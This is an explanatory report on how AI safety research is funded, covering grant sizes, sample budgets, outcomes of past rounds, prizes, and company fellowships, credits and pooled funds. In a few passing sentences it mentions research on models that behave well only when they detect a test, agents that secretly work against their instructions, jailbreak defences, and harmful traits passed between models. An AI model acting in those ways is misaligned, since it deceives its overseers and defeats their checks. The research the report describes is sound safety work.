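Where the applicant lives matters too. SFF can't recommend grants to charities in countries that the US considers adversaries, and it normally funds companies only in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Habryka has found it almost impossible to send grants to Russia or India. An Indian researcher replied that India's restrictions on foreign donations don't cover payment for services, so a research contract might work instead of a grant. Habryka agreed to look into it. Moving abroad can be just as hard, because a grant doesn't include the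 right to live in a country, and many work visas require an employer.

Short grants can also leave people without income between awards. Suppose a researcher's six-month grant ended in June 2026. SFF's main round closed in April, and SFF expected to pay between late September and the end of the year. Even if her application succeeded, she might have gone three to six months without income. She would also have had to apply less than four months into her project, before she had much to show. A speculation grant could cover the gap, but an average BlueDot grant of $7,200 would not last long.

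### Which mistakes each method tends to make

A regrantor or speculator who decides alone can act on knowledge that would not fit in an application, such as how well someone works without supervision. But people know most about their own friends and colleagues, so strangers are at a disadvantage. Open applications are supposed to correct this, and EA Funds expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have thought to ask for. But evaluators with only a few minutes for each application may still favour names they recognise.

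The S-Process has a different weakness, since a project needs only one enthusiastic supporter. If 12 evaluators consider a worthless project and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one will want to fund it is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. Discussion should catch some of these mistakes. A single supporter can also rescue an unusual project that a committee would reject. Mowshowitz worries more about unusual projects being rejected than about bad ones being funded, and expects new donors who rely on large, cautious grantmaking organisations to miss small and strange opportunities.

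The programmes are also less independent than they appear, because they share people and applications. Five of Lightcone Commons' 15 evaluators (Habryka, Mowshowitz, Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen) were among the 18 speculators whom SFF named in 2025. Two other evaluators are Caleb Parikh, who led LTFF, and Lundin, who runs its successor. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and LTFF. Rejected applicants therefore get another chance without filling in another form, but the same sceptical evaluator may review them again.

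Fast programmes are the most likely to check applications too little, though thorough checks can be wasteful for small grants. If ten hours of a reviewer's time cost $1,000, that is 14% of BlueDot's average grant but 0.3% of a $300,000 one. It can make sense to approve the smallest grants quickly, as long as the funder later checks what they achieved. The UK's Alignment Project, by contrast, has experts review its applications. ACX Grants turned down some promising ideas because its evaluators could not examine them closely enough, which avoids bad grants but loses some good ones.

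## What do small grants buy?

A small grant mostly buys a researcher's time, and the rest pays for computing, software and travel. If the grant goes through a university, the university deducts overhead before the researcher can spend any of it.

### What things cost

The training programme MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, paid its trainees $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023. Other funders have paid more. The Long-Term Future Fund (2024) gave one researcher $40,000 for six months, or about $6,700 a month, to build language-model tools for alignment research.

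The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) commonly offered new grantees about 70% of what it expected them to earn in industry. When a reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay instead, another reader replied that universities also offer prestige and job security, which the fund couldn't.

Funding a university researcher costs more than the stipend, because the grant may also have to cover tuition and benefits. Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) put the cost of one doctoral student at more than $60,000 a year. If the university also keeps 30% of the grant for overhead, a funder must pay about $86,000 to leave $60,000 for the student.

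The cost of a workshop depends mainly on travel. One applicant on Manifund asked for $2,050 to present a paper at a 2026 workshop in Seoul. At that price, bringing in 20 people would cost $41,000, not including a room, while a one-day meeting of local researchers costs only a few thousand dollars.

Computing costs vary even more. Renting one GPU (a chip for training and running AI models) around the clock costs about $2,200 a month, assuming a rate of $3 an hour. A heavy user of AI models might pay $200 a month for a subscription. These costs add up for a whole programme. MATS's *Financial Transparency* values the ChatGPT and coding-tool access that OpenAI donated in March 2026 at $120,000, enough to pay for 50 such subscriptions for a year.

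### Two sample budgets

A person working alone might spend $30,000, close to the average award in the grantmaking.ai round, like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Living costs, 5 months at $4,800 | $24,000 |
| AI model subscription, 5 months at $200 | $1,000 |
| GPU time, 500 hours at $3 | $1,500 |
| One conference trip | $2,050 |
| Fiscal sponsor's fee and unexpected costs | $1,450 |
| Total | $30,000 |

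The living costs and the trip are based on the MATS and Manifund figures, and the other prices are assumptions. Living costs take 80% of the money, before tax. At the $6,700 a month that the Long-Term Future Fund paid, the same $24,000 would last less than four months. The GPU time equals one chip running for three weeks, which is enough for many experiments on small open-weight models but far too little to train a large one.

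University projects are usually bigger. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR is funding four projects as part of the UK's Alignment Project, which made 60 grants in its first round, according to UK AISI. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) says each project receives C$165,000 (roughly US$120,000) for one year and may be funded for a second. One of them, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, will use the statistics of rare events to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect, a problem ARC also works on.

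CIFAR supplies computing separately, so a project could spend almost all its cash on people. With assumed Canadian prices, the budget might be:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| University overhead, 10% | C$16,500 |
| Postdoc, salary and benefits | C$90,000 |
| Doctoral student, stipend and tuition | C$42,000 |
| AI model subscriptions for two people | C$6,600 |
| Two conference trips | C$5,700 |
| One-day workshop for 20 local researchers | C$4,200 |
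| Total | C$165,000 |

The professor costs the project nothing because the university already pays their salary. If the university kept 30% instead of 10%, C$115,500 would remain. Paying the postdoc would leave C$25,500, which is not enough for the student. The student also needs several years of funding, so with a one-year grant the professor has to find the rest.

### The 2015 grant round

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round gives the longest view of what small grants in AI safety produce. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to write full proposals, and the institute chose 37 of those proposals. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives a planned total of about $7 million. Its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the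 total as $6.5 million, or about $176,000 per project.

The projects had little in common. One group planned to build simple models of machines that don't resist correction, and another to write software for reasoning about programs that modify themselves. Others organised meetings, including a one-day summit in Washington on AI and jobs. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). With $8,700 from another funder, it paid for a part-time researcher for a little over a year and for small workshop and website costs.

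Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for the round, reviewed it after a year and a half. By then the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Dividing $7 million by 43 gives about $163,000 per paper. The true cost could be lower, because many of the projects had another year and a half to run, or higher, because the grantees might have written some of the papers without the money.

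Coefficient Giving also looked at the projects its own money had made possible, the roughly eight of the 37 that had been below the cut-off before it offered its grant. Judging from their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This suggests there were more worthwhile projects than the original budget could cover. But grantees wrote those reports themselves, and some of the eight might have received money anyway if the institute had trimmed other grants.

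The staff thought nine projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the round, and another four were especially likely to help the field grow. But eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and the staff thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. The same was probably true of at least some of the six policy projects. The staff also worried more than before about applicants who relabel their existing research as AI safety without changing it.

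The staff had low confidence in these judgements because they had not studied the projects in depth. They weren't outsiders either, since Daniel Dewey, whose views the review relied on, had helped run the round before joining Open Philanthropy. The institute's staff also read the review before publication.

The institute had lowered the average grant to fund more projects, which worried some applicants. Many projects ended up with about $60,000 a year for three years, less than the reviewers expected one doctoral student to cost. The institute also paid the three-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan hires and get their universities' approval.

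### What became of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, followed up 23 grants worth $803,650 from two of the fund's rounds, at least two years after they were made. Sempere left out five others because of a possible conflict of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
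| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) met or beat expectations. If all six projects with unknown outcomes had succeeded, the share would be 74%. Those six projects received more money than any other group in the table.

Sempere worked alone and relied mostly on brief online searches, so some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find results. "Expected" also meant what Sempere thought reasonable, so a project with a modest aim could count as a success by achieving it.

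Some of the fund's grants paid for things other than research. It gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His nine videos over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before the grant. Sempere put the cost at about seven cents a view but couldn't tell whether any viewers had become researchers or donors. A $50,000 grant kept a community centre in Moscow open until it could support itself.

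Grantees who had already done similar work did better. A funder could improve its success rate by waiting for people to prove themselves through unpaid work, but it would then miss those who can't afford to work for free.

Funders' own success stories are more impressive, though funders choose which ones to tell. In *Marius Hobbhahn*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund describes a nine-month stipend for a doctoral student in Germany who later published several papers and founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for a benchmark that tests whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The researchers found that models often don't, even when they probably have the knowledge they need.

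### MATS trainees

MATS turns large grants into small ones by spending part of its money on stipends for trainees. Coefficient and Good Ventures supplied about $20 million of the $20.9 million that MATS received in cash donations in 2025.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of people who took part in MATS's first four programmes, between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% said they were working on AI alignment or control, whether in a job, in an internship or independently.

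Only 46% of the alumni replied, however, which implies that there were about 157 in total, of whom about 56 said they were doing this work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys.

Three alumni told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. The third helped start-ups that aim to make AI safer.

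A 2025 survey drew 123 replies. The analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that their opinions of how much MATS helped are not a controlled estimate. In the 2024 report, 30% said they would have joined MATS even without a stipend.

### The missing comparison group

These studies describe what happened to people who got money, but not what would have happened to them without it. Funders choose promising applicants, many of whom would have done well anyway. One way around this is to compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

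In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They suggested that rejected researchers often found money elsewhere. A grant could make more difference to a newcomer to alignment research, who has fewer other sources of money than an established medical researcher.

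AI safety funders could run such a study cheaply. The grantmaking.ai round left dozens of endorsed applicants without money, and researchers could compare them with the 33 who received grants. But one round would be too small to give a firm answer. If 60% of the funded applicants and 40% of about 58 unfunded ones were working on AI safety two years later, the gap could plausibly be due to chance. The organisers may also have chosen the best of the endorsed projects. To avoid that problem, a funder could pick at random among applicants it considers equally good.

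### Paying for finished work

Prizes avoid part of this uncertainty, because the funder sees the research before paying. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which started in 2026, uses both grants and prizes to support work on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it and to help them do so. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, manages the fund as an unpaid volunteer. He planned to give at least $200,000 in the first year, about half of it in prizes (Harms, *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, 2026).

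For the grants, more than 100 people asked for about $2.5 million in total. Harms's *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* lists the eight awards, worth $132,000:

| Grant | Recipient | Work |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | Newcomer who studied corrigibility for a graduate thesis | Build a test of corrigibility and train models to pass it |
| $20,000 | Founder of a robotics company | Map how models represent corrigibility internally |
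| $20,000 | Independent researcher | Give models a separate channel for reporting their own misbehaviour |
| $20,000 | Philosophy graduate and an economist | Spend eight weeks on a mathematical definition |
| $20,000 | New research group | Study how to find out what drives an AI agent's decisions |
| $12,500 | AI engineer in Tokyo | Make games about correcting an AI |
| $3,000 | Undergraduate | Train an existing model to be corrigible |
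| $1,500 | Physician | Study cases where an AI overrides a person for their own good |

Harms cares more about grantees' careers than about their projects. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms writes that if $25,000 moves someone from capabilities work to alignment, the career change matters far more than the project it funded. Harms admits that this is hard, because few people change direction easily and those who do often drift away again. Some of the best grantees might later join an AI company.

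A prize can't help someone who needs money to start, but Harms thinks it can sometimes buy more research per dollar because many people may compete for it. Suppose five researchers each work for two months and the best one wins $20,000. The funder gets ten months of work for $2,000 a month. At MATS's rate of $4,800 a month, the researchers' living costs total $48,000, so together they cover the other $28,000 themselves, and four of them earn nothing. Prizes therefore suit people with savings, a salary or another grant.

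Prizes can also attract many entries for little money. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *AI alignment prize winners and next round* that a $5,000 prize drew more than 40 entries in about two months. They liked the results enough to raise the prize to $15,000, and divided it among six winners. The AI Alignment Awards, a 2023 contest, drew 118 submissions on two problems, one of them corrigibility. It awarded seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five of $1,000, so about 90% of the submissions won nothing. ARC's much larger contest on eliciting latent knowledge produced useful ideas but no solution.

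Those contests asked for new entries by a deadline. Harms instead looks for good work already published during the year, and nobody has to apply. By the end of September the fund had paid $75,000 in prizes, according to Manifund, and hoped to award more than $60,000 in December. Some of this money rewards work that people would have done anyway, especially in the first round, before they knew the fund would continue.

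Harms intends the two methods to work together, with a grant to start a project and a prize if it goes well. The same work can win more than once, even in later years. An investor could also support a researcher in return for a share of any future prize, which would move the risk to someone better able to bear it. Investors would have to trust that the prizes will still exist, and Harms doesn't guarantee the fund will continue.

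### Thousands of small grants or one large one?

Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution would pay for about 5,300 grants of $30,000. The base award is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

A researcher with five months of funding can't organise a project like Resolution's. Resolution argues that universities and small nonprofits work too slowly to keep up with the AI companies, which have more resources and learn faster from their results. It plans to put many leading researchers from related areas into close-knit teams, with enough computing for AI models to do part of the work. It will pay well above nonprofit and academic rates, but won't match the shares that frontier AI companies offer.

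A large grant also takes less work to award per dollar. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. At ten hours each, assessing those 5,300 small grants would take 53,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. But *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, by the departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that evaluators' hours matter less than the ability to notice important ideas that others have overlooked.

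Research on science funding in general gives some support to small grants. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie examined university researchers in three fields funded by Canada's main science council. Researchers with more money published somewhat more and were cited somewhat more, but they had fewer publications and citations per dollar. Those whose funding rose didn't reliably do better afterwards.

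That finding applies only partly to alignment research. The Canadian researchers already had salaries and laboratories, so even a small grant could pay directly for experiments. An independent alignment researcher has to spend most of a small grant on rent and food. The study also compared only grants to individual professors, all far smaller than Resolution's, so it can't show whether a new organisation with its own teams and computers would produce more than the same money spread among thousands of people. Counting papers is also a poor way to measure alignment research, since one method that works on real systems could matter more than hundreds of papers.

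Defenders of small grants usually reply that somebody has to find the people who will later deserve large ones. EA Funds makes this argument for its new Transformative AI Fund. It expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon, thinks the field has too few organisations to use it, and wants to make early grants quickly and accept that some will fail. Hobbhahn's stipend is a good example, since Apollo Research later attracted other funders, including Jan Beckers's foundation in Berlin.

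If one in a hundred grants of $30,000 led to an organisation like Apollo, each such organisation would cost $3 million in grants, less than 2% of what Coefficient has promised Resolution. But nobody knows the true rate, and some founders would have succeeded without the first grant. Russell, for example, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute before Open Philanthropy paid to launch CHAI, but he was already one of the best-known researchers in AI.

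Some funders are trying to connect the stages. BlueDot gives seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 and offers to introduce recipients to Coefficient and Longview. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, offers those organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million as they grow. Harms gave $20,000 to the new research group in the table partly to encourage bigger funders to support it. Resolution will use a small part of its base award to fund alignment research elsewhere.

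For now, the field can afford both small and large grants. Funding all the endorsed projects that the grantmaking.ai round turned away would cost only about 1% as much as Resolution's grant. But a funder with $160 million couldn't easily spend it all on small grants, because that would take about 5,300 good projects and the round's reviewers endorsed fewer than 100. It could instead fund several medium-sized groups with different approaches, which would protect it if one approach failed, as MIRI's private research programme did. Coefficient has limited its risk by making about a third of Resolution's money conditional.

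### What AI assistance changes

AI models now make real progress on theoretical research, which is one of Resolution's main reasons for starting when it did. They also let people with small budgets attempt projects that used to need an experienced engineer. The undergraduate in Harms's list plans to train a model to be corrigible for $3,000. Harms joked that the student might finish before the $35,000 grantee, who is attempting the same thing as part of a larger project.

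In the $30,000 budget above, living costs are 24 times the cost of AI models. If better use of AI let the researcher finish a month early, the $4,800 saved would buy two years of the subscription or 1,600 more hours of GPU time. A researcher whose experiments depend on running models continuously might sensibly spend more on computing and fund fewer months of work.

The same change strengthens the case for large grants. When people do all the work, an organisation can grow only as fast as it hires. If AI can do much of it, an organisation can turn money for computing into research more directly. Resolution will have far more of that money than any recipient of a small grant. Research groups will still need people who can choose good questions and recognise wrong answers.

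Automation may make it harder for beginners to find work. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that automation was raising the standard for getting hired. Small grants give newcomers time to reach that standard, but an AI model may now be able to finish in an afternoon the kind of project that would once have impressed an employer.

The studies of past grantees cover people who received their money before 2026, so they can't show how much more a funded person produces now. Counting papers or lines of code will also become less useful as AI makes both easier to produce. Harms has already seen this in grant applications. Some of the weakest listed many successful test runs but contained little about corrigibility.

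## By which routes does company money reach outside researchers?

AI companies support outside researchers through fellowships, grants, free computing power and shared funds. A company has the most control over a fellowship, where it picks the researcher, suggests the project and supervises the work, and the least over a shared fund run by a government. Companies also pay evaluators to test their models, but in that case they are buying a service.

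### Fellowships

More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, each doing four months of full-time research. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows in the US $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing per fellow over the four months. The pay is about $16,700 a month, roughly three and a half times what MATS paid its trainees in 2023.

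Anthropic selects fellows through references, technical tests and interviews. Its researchers then pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. The projects must fit Anthropic's research priorities, which range from interpretability to the welfare of AI systems. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the programme now also has tracks in machine learning systems and in economics and policy, so some fellows may not work on safety.

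The company gets useful research and recruits in return. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic calls this work a key component of the safeguards on some of its models. More than 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety, after four months in which the company could see how they worked.

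Other researchers benefit too, because fellows are expected to aim for a public result such as a paper. More than 65% have published work from their fellowship. In one project, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no visible connection to birds. Harmful traits spread the same way, but only when both models started from the same base model. Another group released free tools for tracing the steps inside a model.

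Fellows mainly use open-weight models and public APIs, which let a program send text to a company's model and receive its answers. So outsiders can repeat many of the fellows' experiments.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is newer and still a pilot. OpenAI (2026) scheduled it to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with OpenAI staff as mentors, and expects each fellow to produce a substantial result such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows receive a monthly stipend and API credits, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. The announcement doesn't give the size of the stipend. Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, hosts both companies' fellows.

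Neither company said in its call for applications whether it can delay a fellow's paper or ask for changes. Both want results to be public, but that goal doesn't give fellows a right to publish.

### Direct grants

With a direct grant, the company chooses the recipient and usually the topics, but the researcher works without daily supervision. OpenAI launched a large programme of this kind, the *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in late 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The programme offered $10 million in total. University groups, nonprofits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

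OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline and welcomed people who had never worked on alignment. It was particularly interested in three topics:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation: whether a weak supervisor, such as a person, can train a much more capable model to behave well.
- Interpretability, including whether researchers could build a lie detector for AI.
- Scalable oversight: using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems.

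These topics suited OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people. Applicants could also propose other topics, and OpenAI listed some, such as honesty and resistance to attacks.

OpenAI may have paid for only part of its $10 million Fast Grants programme. A commenter on the EA Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. If so, OpenAI put in at most $5 million.

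OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, 2026). Anthropic now lists Leike as a potential mentor for its fellows. It is unclear how much of the $10 million OpenAI had paid by May 2024, or who managed the grants after that. A student who started a one-year fellowship in early 2024 would have been less than halfway through. Even if OpenAI paid every grant in full, the students and professors it had drawn into the field could no longer count on that team for further support.

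OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and disbanded Mission Alignment, the successor to its superalignment team, in February 2026. Two months later it announced the Safety Fellowship, a few hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported on the earlier closures.

Mercor's $5 million fund is a current example of direct grants. Mercor chooses the recipients and accepts applications at any time. An award can cover researchers' hours, conference costs, API fees and the time of experts on Mercor's own platform, so some of the money may never leave the company. Manifund reports that small companies can apply only if they don't sell AI training data, which rules out many of Mercor's competitors.

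Google DeepMind jointly ran a 2026 call for research on how groups of AI agents can interact safely. Its partners included Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's research agency ARIA and Google's charitable arm. Together they offered up to $10 million, in grants of up to $1 million over one or two years. The call closed in August.

### Credits and access

Free computing gives a company less say over the research, but the researcher has to use the company's product on the company's terms. MATS received credits worth about $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024 and about $100,000 from Google in November 2025, and later received $120,000 in subscriptions from OpenAI. MATS could pass these on to its trainees, and each company gained users who may later choose or recommend its tools.

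NVIDIA's pledge of $250 million in computing power is about 2,000 times as large as OpenAI's gift to MATS. NVIDIA will supply $50 million a year through British cloud companies, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The recipients include Imperial College London and two projects led by Oxford and University College London. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) notes that NVIDIA did not explain how it would divide the computing power among them when it announced the pledge in October.

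At $3 an hour per chip, $50 million would keep about 1,900 chips running all year, far more than most university groups could afford. This computing time costs NVIDIA less than a customer would pay, because the price includes NVIDIA's profit on the chips. The company also benefits if a generation of safety researchers writes software for its hardware.

Thinking Machines Lab, which offers credits of up to $50,000, has a clearer interest in the results. It had recently released its own open-weight models when it announced the grants. One project it suggests is training models to become better at defending computers without becoming much better at attacking them. A method that worked would make the company's next model safer to release, though it would also help other developers.

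Access to a model can matter more than cash because some kinds of access aren't for sale. Suppose a researcher suspects a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Through an API, she can compare its answers to realistic and artificial prompts. If she has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, she can look for an internal signal that it is being tested and see what happens when she suppresses that signal. To find out when this behavior emerged, she needs copies of the model saved during training. Only the developer of a private model has those copies.

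OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that company laboratories have an advantage in work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing, which independent researchers often find hard to do. It adds that the laboratories don't have this advantage in many other kinds of useful research. For example, ARC can do its work on random networks with mathematics and a modest computer, without any company's permission.

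Terms of use can still restrict researchers who have access to a model. AI companies commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards or use its answers to train a competing model. A researcher might ask a model a thousand times for help with a cyberattack to measure how often it refuses. A criminal might send the same messages, so the company's automatic checks could block her account during the experiment. Companies can make exceptions for researchers, but the research then depends on permission that the company can withdraw.

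A company can also change or retire a model, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Open-weight models avoid these problems because researchers can keep their own copies, but these models may not behave like the most capable private ones.

### The Frontier Model Forum's fund

Companies can pool their money so that none of them chooses the recipients alone. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, which set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations also contributed. The Forum has not published how much came from each funder.

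The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the fund at first. It invited selected researchers to apply for the first round, which was for work on ways to test models for dangerous abilities. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024) limits grants to research on deployed versions of models. Researchers could therefore study what the public was using, but not a more capable model that a company was still testing or using internally.

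In June 2025 Meridian, the fund's outside administrator, announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, began to manage the fund itself. That December the Forum named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who had received over $5 million in total, or about $450,000 each. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several projects on whether AI could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. Apollo Research's project was closer to alignment. It aimed to use only the visible behaviour of AI agents to catch those that secretly work against their instructions.

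Companies can use such tests on their own models, and a shared standard saves each from designing its own. The fund named no new recipients in the first ten months of 2026 and seems to be winding down. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project gives companies less control because a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs it. AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR, another backer. OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million, or about $36 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of that total.

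UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI judged each on whether it was relevant, feasible, original and practical, and whether the team could carry it out, then shortlisted 101. Each of those teams had about four weeks to improve its proposal with help from an assigned adviser before a separate panel assessed the final version.

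AISI funded 60 projects, about 7% of the applications and 59% of the shortlist. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000, more than ten times a typical small grant.

In one project, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and when it would help to make a system forget what it has learned about a user. Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

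OpenAI says its money only lets the project fund more of the proposals that experts have already reviewed, and does not influence how the project selects recipients. The timing supports this, since full applications were due in October 2025 and AISI announced OpenAI's contribution four months later, together with the winners. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects at the average grant size. The gift may therefore have increased the number of projects AISI funded without affecting how it ranked them.

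But OpenAI was speaking only for itself. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (UK AISI, 2025) allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, and AISI would consider those reviews in the final decisions. Anthropic and Amazon were already backers. AISI has not published which funders reviewed applications, so companies may have influenced some choices.

Companies also have ties to some of the seven experts who advise on the fund's research focus. UK AISI lists one of them, Sydney Levine, as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Another, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. But most of the seven are university professors, and the fund's wide range of subjects doesn't suggest that it follows any one company's plans.

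AISI normally pays each month for work already done, after the researchers report their progress, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries until the money arrives, but a new nonprofit may struggle to.

Another weakness of such funds is that later rounds may not happen. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised that the second round would open in the summer of 2026. UK AISI later wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. Researchers who had planned to apply, or whose one-year grants were about to end, had to look elsewhere for funding.

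### How much of the money comes from companies?

The table gives a rough estimate for 2026, covering the programmes with published figures. The main unknown is the number of Anthropic fellows in one year. The estimate uses an assumed 120 fellows at $125,000 each, with the number based on the total of more than 200 since early 2025.

| Source | Amount | How reliable the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | $15M | Depends on the assumed number of fellows |
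| Google DeepMind's joint call | $10M | A maximum that includes other funders' money |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5M | Published by OpenAI |
| Mercor's fund | $5M | Published, but Mercor may spend it over several years |
| Total | $37.5M | |

The main philanthropic funders expected to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, so company support would be about 2% of the combined total. Counting NVIDIA's first $50 million of computing, at NVIDIA's own valuation, would raise the share to about 4.5%. If we leave out both NVIDIA's computing and Anthropic's fellows, whom some people would not count as independent, the share falls to just over 1%.

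The companies' share of funding for alignment research alone could be much higher, because the philanthropic total also covers policy, training and other work. If only a quarter of the philanthropic money but all the company money in the table goes to alignment research, that share is 7.5%, or about 16% counting NVIDIA's computing.

The estimate also counts the OpenAI Foundation as a philanthropic funder, although its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. If the $250 million it was expected to give were counted as company money, the company share would rise from 2% to about 15%. Donations from AI companies' employees are harder to reclassify because they often pass through other funds that don't name every donor.

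Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have not disclosed what they gave to the Alignment Project, but even if companies had supplied its whole £27 million, their share of the combined total would rise only from 2% to about 3.5%. None of the cash donations listed in MATS's accounts for 2025 came directly from an AI company, which also suggests that companies supply little of the cash.

OpenAI has not published the total cost of its fellowship, and payments under private testing contracts rarely become public. Nobody can reliably price early access to an unreleased model, because there is no market for it. A researcher funded entirely by a foundation could still be unable to continue her work if one company closed her account.

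## Does company money change what researchers study and report?

AI companies supply only a small share of the cash for outside safety research, but they could still influence it. They can choose which topics or people to fund, and they can set conditions on access to their models or on what researchers publish. Researchers may also want jobs at these companies later, and those who depend on a company may censor themselves.

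In medicine, strong evidence shows that sponsorship makes published results more favourable to the sponsor. AI companies and universities publish on different safety topics, but the main comparison of their papers doesn't show that company grants caused the difference.

### How money can influence honest research

Company money can change what researchers study without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose 50 researchers work on interpretability and another 50 on provably safe design. If a company pays for 50 more people to work on interpretability, that topic grows from half of the field to two-thirds. *The Science for Profit Model* describes companies that shift research in this way on purpose, by paying for sound studies of subjects that can't hurt them.

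In this example, safe design still has its 50 researchers. The effect would be worse if the company hired 20 of them and only 30 newcomers. Interpretability would again have 100 people, but safe design would have lost 40% of its researchers.

At present, company grants alone could shift the whole field only modestly. If companies supplied 16% of the money for outside alignment research, which is a fairly high estimate, and spent it all on a topic that gets half of everyone else's money, that topic's share would rise from 50% to 58%. A small topic could much more easily come to depend on company money.

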